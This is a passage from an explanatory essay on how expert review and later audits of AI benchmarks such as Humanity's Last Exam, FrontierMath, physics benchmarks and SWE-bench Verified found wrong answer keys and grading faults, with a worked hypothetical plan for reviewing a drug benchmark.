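where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts the result into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Only the ratio of *h* to *t* affects the result. If maintainers did every task ten times as fast as contractors, using their times would divide every *t* by ten, and the estimate of *h* would also fall to a tenth. A model with a horizon of 110 minutes would then have one of 11 minutes without doing anything differently. The real effect on METR's main results would be smaller, because most of those tasks need little background knowledge.

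The success rates of the models METR tested, all now long outdated, fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. This makes sense, since a model is also new to the software. The owner of the drug benchmark should likewise time pharmacists who are new to the items, and report how much those pharmacists knew beforehand.

Familiarity helped with grading. When several maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors, and they needed 3.5 minutes per solution instead of 8. Maintainers decide what goes into their software, so their shared view comes close to defining a good solution. Pharmacists don't have that authority over what counts as good treatment, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence that their judgment is correct.

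### Dividing the work in a team of four

A workable rule is that people who know the subject but not the project should judge whether a key is right, while someone who knows the project should check whatever depends on its rules. Nobody on the team should know which result the owner hopes for. With four reviewers, as many as on RandomBench's bilingual panel, the owner of the drug benchmark could hire three pharmacists who are new to the project and one who knows it:

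1. Two of the new pharmacists answer 120 items each without seeing the keys. They have 40 items in common, so together they cover all 200. They get only the instructions that a model would get, and they don't discuss the items.
2. The experienced reviewer compares their answers with the keys, checks wording, units and format against the guidelines, and lists the disputed items. She doesn't decide whose answer is right.
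3. The third new pharmacist settles the disputes. The owner mixes the disputed items with an equal number of undisputed ones, removes the writers' names and doesn't reveal which answer is the key.
4. After a repair, the item goes to one of the new pharmacists who hasn't seen it.

This costs about $9,200 if 30 items are in dispute, assuming a rate of $100 an hour, 15 minutes for each item answered or adjudicated, and five minutes for each of the experienced reviewer's checks. Most of that pays for the 240 blind answers. An owner on a tight budget can save $1,000 by dropping the overlap of 40 items, but this removes the only measure of how much two newcomers agree.

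By the end of the review, all three newcomers know the task, so the owner needs new people to give the blind answers for a second edition. One of the three can take over the experienced reviewer's job. If the field has no more specialists, returning reviewers can still answer newly written items blind, but the owner should give them topics they didn't review the first time.

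## What later audits found in expert-reviewed benchmarks

Any errors that reviewers miss before a benchmark's release continue to affect its scores. An *audit* is a check of a finished benchmark, or of a sample from it, and is the closest thing to a test of whether the review worked. Auditors have checked several well-known benchmarks that experts wrote and other experts reviewed, and in some they found faults in more than 40% of the questions.

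### How Humanity's Last Exam checked its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, own Humanity's Last Exam and wanted questions that leading models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Contributors first tried each question on several models. All of the models had to answer incorrectly if the question required a short written answer, and all but one had to do so if it was multiple-choice.

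Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. A filter like this lets through nearly every question with a wrong key, so errors made up a larger share of the questions that reached human reviewers than of the original attempts. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields read each question in the first round, but they did not have to fully verify a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. Their main job was to help contributors write precise, closed-ended questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version in *Nature*, shows about 6,000 candidates left after this stage, from which organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set.

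Five minutes is rarely enough to check the answer to a graduate-level question. The benchmark's owners acknowledged this limit and, after the release, paid members of the public to report major errors, in a programme that closed in March 2025. They also recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The first public version had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the final one has 2,500.

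### One set of questions, several error rates

Four months later, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. It used its own literature-search agent on the 321 text-only questions and also consulted outside experts. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading when compared with published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*). In the full breakdown, the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*).

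One question, which could have come from the drug benchmark, asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampules, and an independent expert agreed that the ampule should be used immediately. FutureHouse also noticed that AI research tools often answer "one hour", possibly because of a misleading slide in an online presentation. If FutureHouse is right, models get credit for making the same mistake as the question's writer.

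The owners report lower figures. Phan and colleagues describe two audits of 300 questions each. After the first, the owners looked for warning signs, such as answers that depended on rounding or contributors whose questions reviewers had often rejected, and repaired or removed similar questions. The second audit used a new sample and found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the full set would contain roughly 280 to 490 disputed questions. A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

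Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the auditors counted. The owners used several reviewers and let each question's author answer objections. Phan and colleagues say the 18% would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed.

The drug benchmark shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose 20 of its 200 items are flawed, and three pharmacists review all of them, each independently catching 60% of the flawed items and wrongly objecting to 5% of the sound ones.

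| Objections needed to count an item | Flawed items counted | Sound items counted | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | 26 | 22% |
| Two | 13 | 1 | 7% |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 2% |

None of the three rules gives the true error rate of 10%. The most useful approach is to recheck any item that draws even one objection. If someone then settled every dispute correctly, the owner would find 19 of the 20 flawed items. Author rebuttals are meant to settle disputes this way, but they work only if the better argument decides each one.

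Phan and colleagues give several reasons for not counting every objection as an error. Sometimes one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, even if none is perfect. Phan and colleagues add that experts disagree about as often on other difficult benchmarks, and give HealthBench's physicians as an example.

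The overlooked paper is a good reason to use more than one reviewer and to hear from the question's author. But the author also has co-authorship and perhaps a prize at stake, and reviewers who hear the author's case may give in too easily. The other arguments are hard to reconcile with the rules of Humanity's Last Exam, which require unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. If a question asks for the most plausible option, its wording should make that clear. The comparison with HealthBench is also weak, because its physicians were judging open-ended advice, whereas every question in Humanity's Last Exam is supposed to have one verifiable answer.

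### How much the repaired version changed

Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions for HLE-Verified. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised questions make up 46% of the total, or 73% with the uncertain ones included, but neither figure is an error rate. A question was accepted only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, and some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores.

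The score changes give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. On the text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38.04 percentage points, from 14.44% to 52.48%. On all text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones made up

9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had changes that could affect a score. Some of these changes were small. In computer science, for example, 95% of the faults in question wording were errors of notation, formatting or terminology.

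The repaired questions were easier than the rest for both models. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the rest, while GPT-5.2 scored 52% and about 40%. One possible cause is the original filter, which removed easy questions with correct keys but kept those with wrong keys. Correcting the keys would then leave a group of easy questions.

The other possibility is that the repairs moved the answer keys towards the models' answers. Two outside teams proposed corrections, but so did models, whose instructions included earlier model responses. Experts made the final choice, but a mistake shared by several models can look like strong evidence for a wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues' figures are consistent with both explanations. Specialists who haven't seen the keys or any model's answers could distinguish between the two by answering a sample of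 the repaired questions.

On the full text-only set, the corrections changed the ranking of the seven models only by breaking a tie. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a more demanding review. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a collaboration with over 60 mathematicians on problems that usually take specialists hours or days. Expert mathematicians checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

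In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A new version came out in June. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark.

Chance can't explain the difference between 5% and 42% unless the subsample was tiny. Even if it had contained only 40 problems, two of them with errors, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 17%. Different definitions of an error may explain some of the difference. The 2024 announcement counted "errors requiring correction", while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the later ones "small but critical". These descriptions are similar, but Epoch may have applied a stricter standard the second time.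 The 50 especially hard problems added after the first estimate, known as Tier 4, did not raise the rate, because Epoch corrected or removed 38% of them and 43% of the others.

If the two figures measure the same thing, the second reviewers in 2024 noticed only about one error in eight. Their task was harder than that of the later reviewers. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems, so reviewers had to find mistakes in long arguments without help. By 2026, models could solve most of the problems, and reviewers could look for errors where a model's solution disagreed with the key. It may be generally true that the errors in a very hard benchmark become easy to find only once models are good enough to solve it.

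Wrong answer keys did more damage in FrontierMath than they would in a multiple-choice test, because its answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. If all 147 faults had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. After the corrections, every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

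These scores also indicate that most of the keys in the corrected version are probably right, because a model would rarely match a wrong key by luck. A key that Claude Fable 5 matched could still be wrong if it was based on an AI reviewer's mistake and Claude Fable 5 made the same mistake.

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will check it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense, and that apparently nobody had told Epoch before. The problem's author agreed and thanked the reader who had found the mistake.

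Outsiders can examine only twelve of the problems, because the others are private. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, funded it, commissioned 300 of its questions and owns them. Besiroglu and colleagues state that OpenAI has access to the questions and their solutions, except for 50 randomly chosen solutions that Epoch held back for testing. Epoch kept the right to run its own evaluations on all the questions and publish the results. An independent mathematician who wanted to repeat the audit would need permission to see the private problems. Keeping them private stops most developers from training on them, but it also means the public must rely on Epoch to report any errors.

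### Physics: scores that rose after an audit

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, published in September 2026, covered six benchmarks. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose on all of them:

| Benchmark | Questions audited | Score before | Score after | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 that the model failed | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 that the model failed | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 |
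| UGPhysics | 22 that the model failed | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100, 82 |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 98 that the model failed | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |

On the first four benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. For PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, this meant up to five failed attempts, but for the other two it meant just one. The auditors then dropped the flawed questions instead of repairing them. Dropping questions that a model fails is bound to raise its score. In Humanity's Last Exam, the model's 47.3% on 202 questions corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those were among the 86 questions that the auditors dropped, its score on the remaining 116 would be

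95.5 / 116 ≈ 82%.

The actual score was slightly lower, at 78.7%, so removing the 86 questions is enough to account for the whole rise. The rise is only as trustworthy as the reviewers' verdicts on those questions, and it isn't separate evidence that the verdicts were right.

Nobody checked the 104 questions that the model had passed, so any wrong key that matched its answer remained. The effect on its own score is probably small. If ten of the 104 had such keys and the auditors had dropped them too, the corrected score would have been about 77% instead of 79%. Comparisons with other models are more doubtful, because the audit removed flawed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed but kept those that only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. GPT-5.6-Sol led the three main models on four of the benchmarks before the audit and on all six afterwards. It also leads on the two benchmarks where the choice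 of questions did not depend on its failures, so it may well be the best of the three. A fair ranking would need an audit of a random sample.

The result for CritPt needs a different explanation. The official answers are not public, so the auditors worked out their own. On the 56 questions they covered, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before anyone had repaired the wording, compared with the 32.3% that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported for all 70. The 14 questions that the auditors left out can't account for this. Even if the model had failed all of them, its score on the full set would have been

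0.826 × 56 / 70 ≈ 66%.

Most of the gap must therefore come from how the two groups ran the test and judged the answers, as Ansari and colleagues conclude. The official keys or grading program may have rejected correct answers. The conditions may also have differed, since the auditors' version of the test let the model use tools such as web search. Some of the auditors' solutions may have been wrong in the same way as the model's, because a single specialist handled each question and could use AI, but had to verify the result. Repairing the wording and dropping two questions added only another five points.

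Anthropic has also had experts correct CritPt. They changed 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 21 of their 56 questions. Both efforts support the view that strong models can solve most of the problems, although Anthropic benefits from that conclusion.

### SWE-bench Verified: when tests are the answer key

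SWE-bench measures programming skill with tasks taken from real bugs in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works, so the tests serve as the answer key. In 2024, OpenAI hired software developers to screen the tasks and published the ones that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem with the description or the tests. A similar rule caught 19 of 20 flawed items in the drug example.

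Expert review still missed many faults. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the tasks during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The developers may have missed these faults because a test looks reasonable to someone who has one working repair in mind. Suppose a test expects an error message with specific wording that the task never mentions. The original programmer's repair passes, so nothing seems wrong until a model writes a different repair that works just as well but fails the test. Reviewers could look for such tests by writing their own repair before they see the official one, but this takes far longer than reading. It would take less work to collect several repairs from different models and have a developer examine those that fail.

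### Which of these faults are annotator bias

The figure in an audit that reports "30% errors" combines faults with very different causes. Ansari and colleagues separated some of these causes when they classified 308 failures, attributing 194 to the question or answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

Grader faults come from the scoring method, not from the annotators who wrote the questions. One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model's answer was *P*/(3√6) and the key was √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and scored the answer as zero. A better program would fix this error without new expert review.

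Some wrong answer keys are simple mistakes. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. The key was −√2, although neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The contributor had the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line, and the correct value is 2 − √2.

Other questions can't be answered. A PRISM-Physics item asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives no distance, speed or timing. Most likely, someone copied the question without the information that came before it.

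A question in UGPhysics comes closer to annotator bias. It asks whether an object on a spring with friction can sometimes return to its resting position faster when friction is below a certain level, known as critical damping. The answer key incorrectly gives "no." Students commonly learn that critical damping gives the fastest return, but this holds only if the object must settle without overshooting. With less friction, it can pass through the resting position sooner. A writer who relies on the rule would make the same mistake on every similar question, and so might a reviewer who learned physics from the same textbooks.

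However, one example can't establish a consistent lean. An auditor would have to group the errors by writer and check whether each writer's errors lean in one direction. HLE-Verified and the physics audit group them by subject and type instead. The owners of Humanity's Last Exam have each contributor's name, and used the names to look for questions by people with low acceptance rates. But nearly 1,000 people contributed to the 2,500 questions, so most wrote too few to reveal a pattern.

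Errors can push scores in one direction even when no annotator is biased. Even if the contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made unrelated mistakes, the filter would have kept mainly the ones that lower models' scores, so replacing the contributors would achieve little.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

Most of these audits used AI for part of the work. AI can read far more questions than any group of experts could, and the mistakes it flags are often real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas and calculations. Experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). The rate could differ for benchmark questions, which are shorter than papers but may have answers that are harder to verify.

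That percentage covers only the flagged items. If a model flagged 30 of the 200 drug items at the same accuracy, about 25 would have real faults, and the owner would still know nothing about the other 170. The owner could have a pharmacist answer 40 of those 170 without seeing the answer keys. If the pharmacist found no errors, the 170 could still contain about ten errors, plus any that the pharmacist can't recognise.

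An AI reviewer is least reliable when it makes the same mistake as the question's writer. On the ampule question, for example, AI tools repeated an answer that FutureHouse considered wrong, so a model that checked the answer key by solving the question would approve that answer. This weakness matters more in subjects where people and models rely on the same few sources than in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer itself.

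AI can also influence the human reviewers. For the four physics benchmarks with selected questions, physics doctoral students saw the answer key, the model's response and an AI's preliminary review before giving their verdict. Two students examined 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). In 34 of the 56 cases, one student blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the grader. In the other 22, only one student blamed the model. A third reviewer settled all 56. The final count for these benchmarks has only 12 model errors in 250 questions, so the decisions in those 22 cases could have changed it considerably.

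The students' disagreements show that they did not simply copy the AI's verdict, but they may still have leaned towards it. An audit can measure this by hiding the preliminary review from a random half of the reviewers. If those who see it clear the model more often, the review has affected their judgement, though it could have made them more or less accurate.

Auditors can also use models' confidence to find faulty questions. After Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on a scale of 100. An auditor could start with the questions on which several models are unusually unsure. Because the rise was so small, this method will also flag many questions that are sound but difficult, so it can help auditors decide which questions to check first but not which to drop.

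### What the auditors had at stake

The people who run an audit choose what to check and what to count, and most of them care about the result.

| Audit | Who ran it | Interest in the result | What they checked | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | FutureHouse | It builds the agent that did much of the checking | 321 chemistry and biology questions | FutureHouse |
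| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | The owners | The reputation of their benchmark | Two samples of 300, and a subset in biology, chemistry and health | The owners, after authors' rebuttals |
| HLE-Verified, 2026 | Alibaba | Its Qwen models take the test | All 2,500 questions | Alibaba's own experts |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Epoch AI | Its own benchmark, with OpenAI's funding | All 350 problems | Epoch AI, after human review |
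| Physics, 2026 | Yale University and Jump Trading | No benchmark or model of their own among those tested | Mostly questions that one model had failed | A third reviewer, where two disagreed |

In biology and chemistry, FutureHouse reported an error rate of 29%, while the benchmark's owners reported 18%. Each estimate fits the interests of the group that made it, since finding many errors would show what FutureHouse's agent can do, and the owners had a reason to find few. This doesn't mean that either group was dishonest, because each had a defensible rule for counting. But people tend to be more convinced by a rule that suits them, so an auditor should publish the count under several rules, as Phan and colleagues did when they added the 25% estimate.

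The scores show no sign that the corrections favored Alibaba's own models, although the company could have gained if they had. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained eight to nine points, about the same as the average for other companies' models. This comparison is possible only because Zhai and colleagues published every model's scores before and after the corrections.

Epoch's result is more persuasive because it was embarrassing for Epoch, which had put its benchmark's error rate at 5% and then announced that it was 42%. Epoch did have something to gain, since a benchmark with so many wrong answer keys could no longer measure the best models. OpenAI was in a similar position with SWE-bench Verified. It criticised a benchmark that it had paid to screen, but the faulty tests had also been lowering its own coding models' scores.

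The physics auditors had the least obvious stake in the result. The trading firm Jump Trading supported the research with a gift, and two of its employees were among the core contributors. None of the six benchmarks belonged to them or to Yale. However, researchers gain attention from striking results, and finding that models answer these questions almost perfectly is more striking than finding some errors in the benchmark.

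Paying the public to report errors brings in people with no stake in the benchmark, but the owner still judges the reports. Under Scale AI's terms for Humanity's Last Exam, only the owners decided which errors counted and who got paid. Their employees and contractors could not take part. Anyone who posted an error publicly lost the chance of a reward, because public posts could leak questions into training data. The owners promised to publish a list of reported errors, but a critic who wanted to dispute a rejection publicly still had to give up the chance of a reward.

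The owner of the drug benchmark could reduce these problems by planning the audit with a likely critic, such as a company whose model scored badly. Before anyone looks at an item, they would agree on what counts as an error and draw 60 items at random, including some that models pass. Each side would name one pharmacist to answer all 60 without seeing the answer key, and a third pharmacist, accepted by both sides, would settle disputes. At 15 minutes per item and $100 an hour, the first two pharmacists' work would cost $3,000. Sixty items would be too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, but more than enough to distinguish 5% from 40%.
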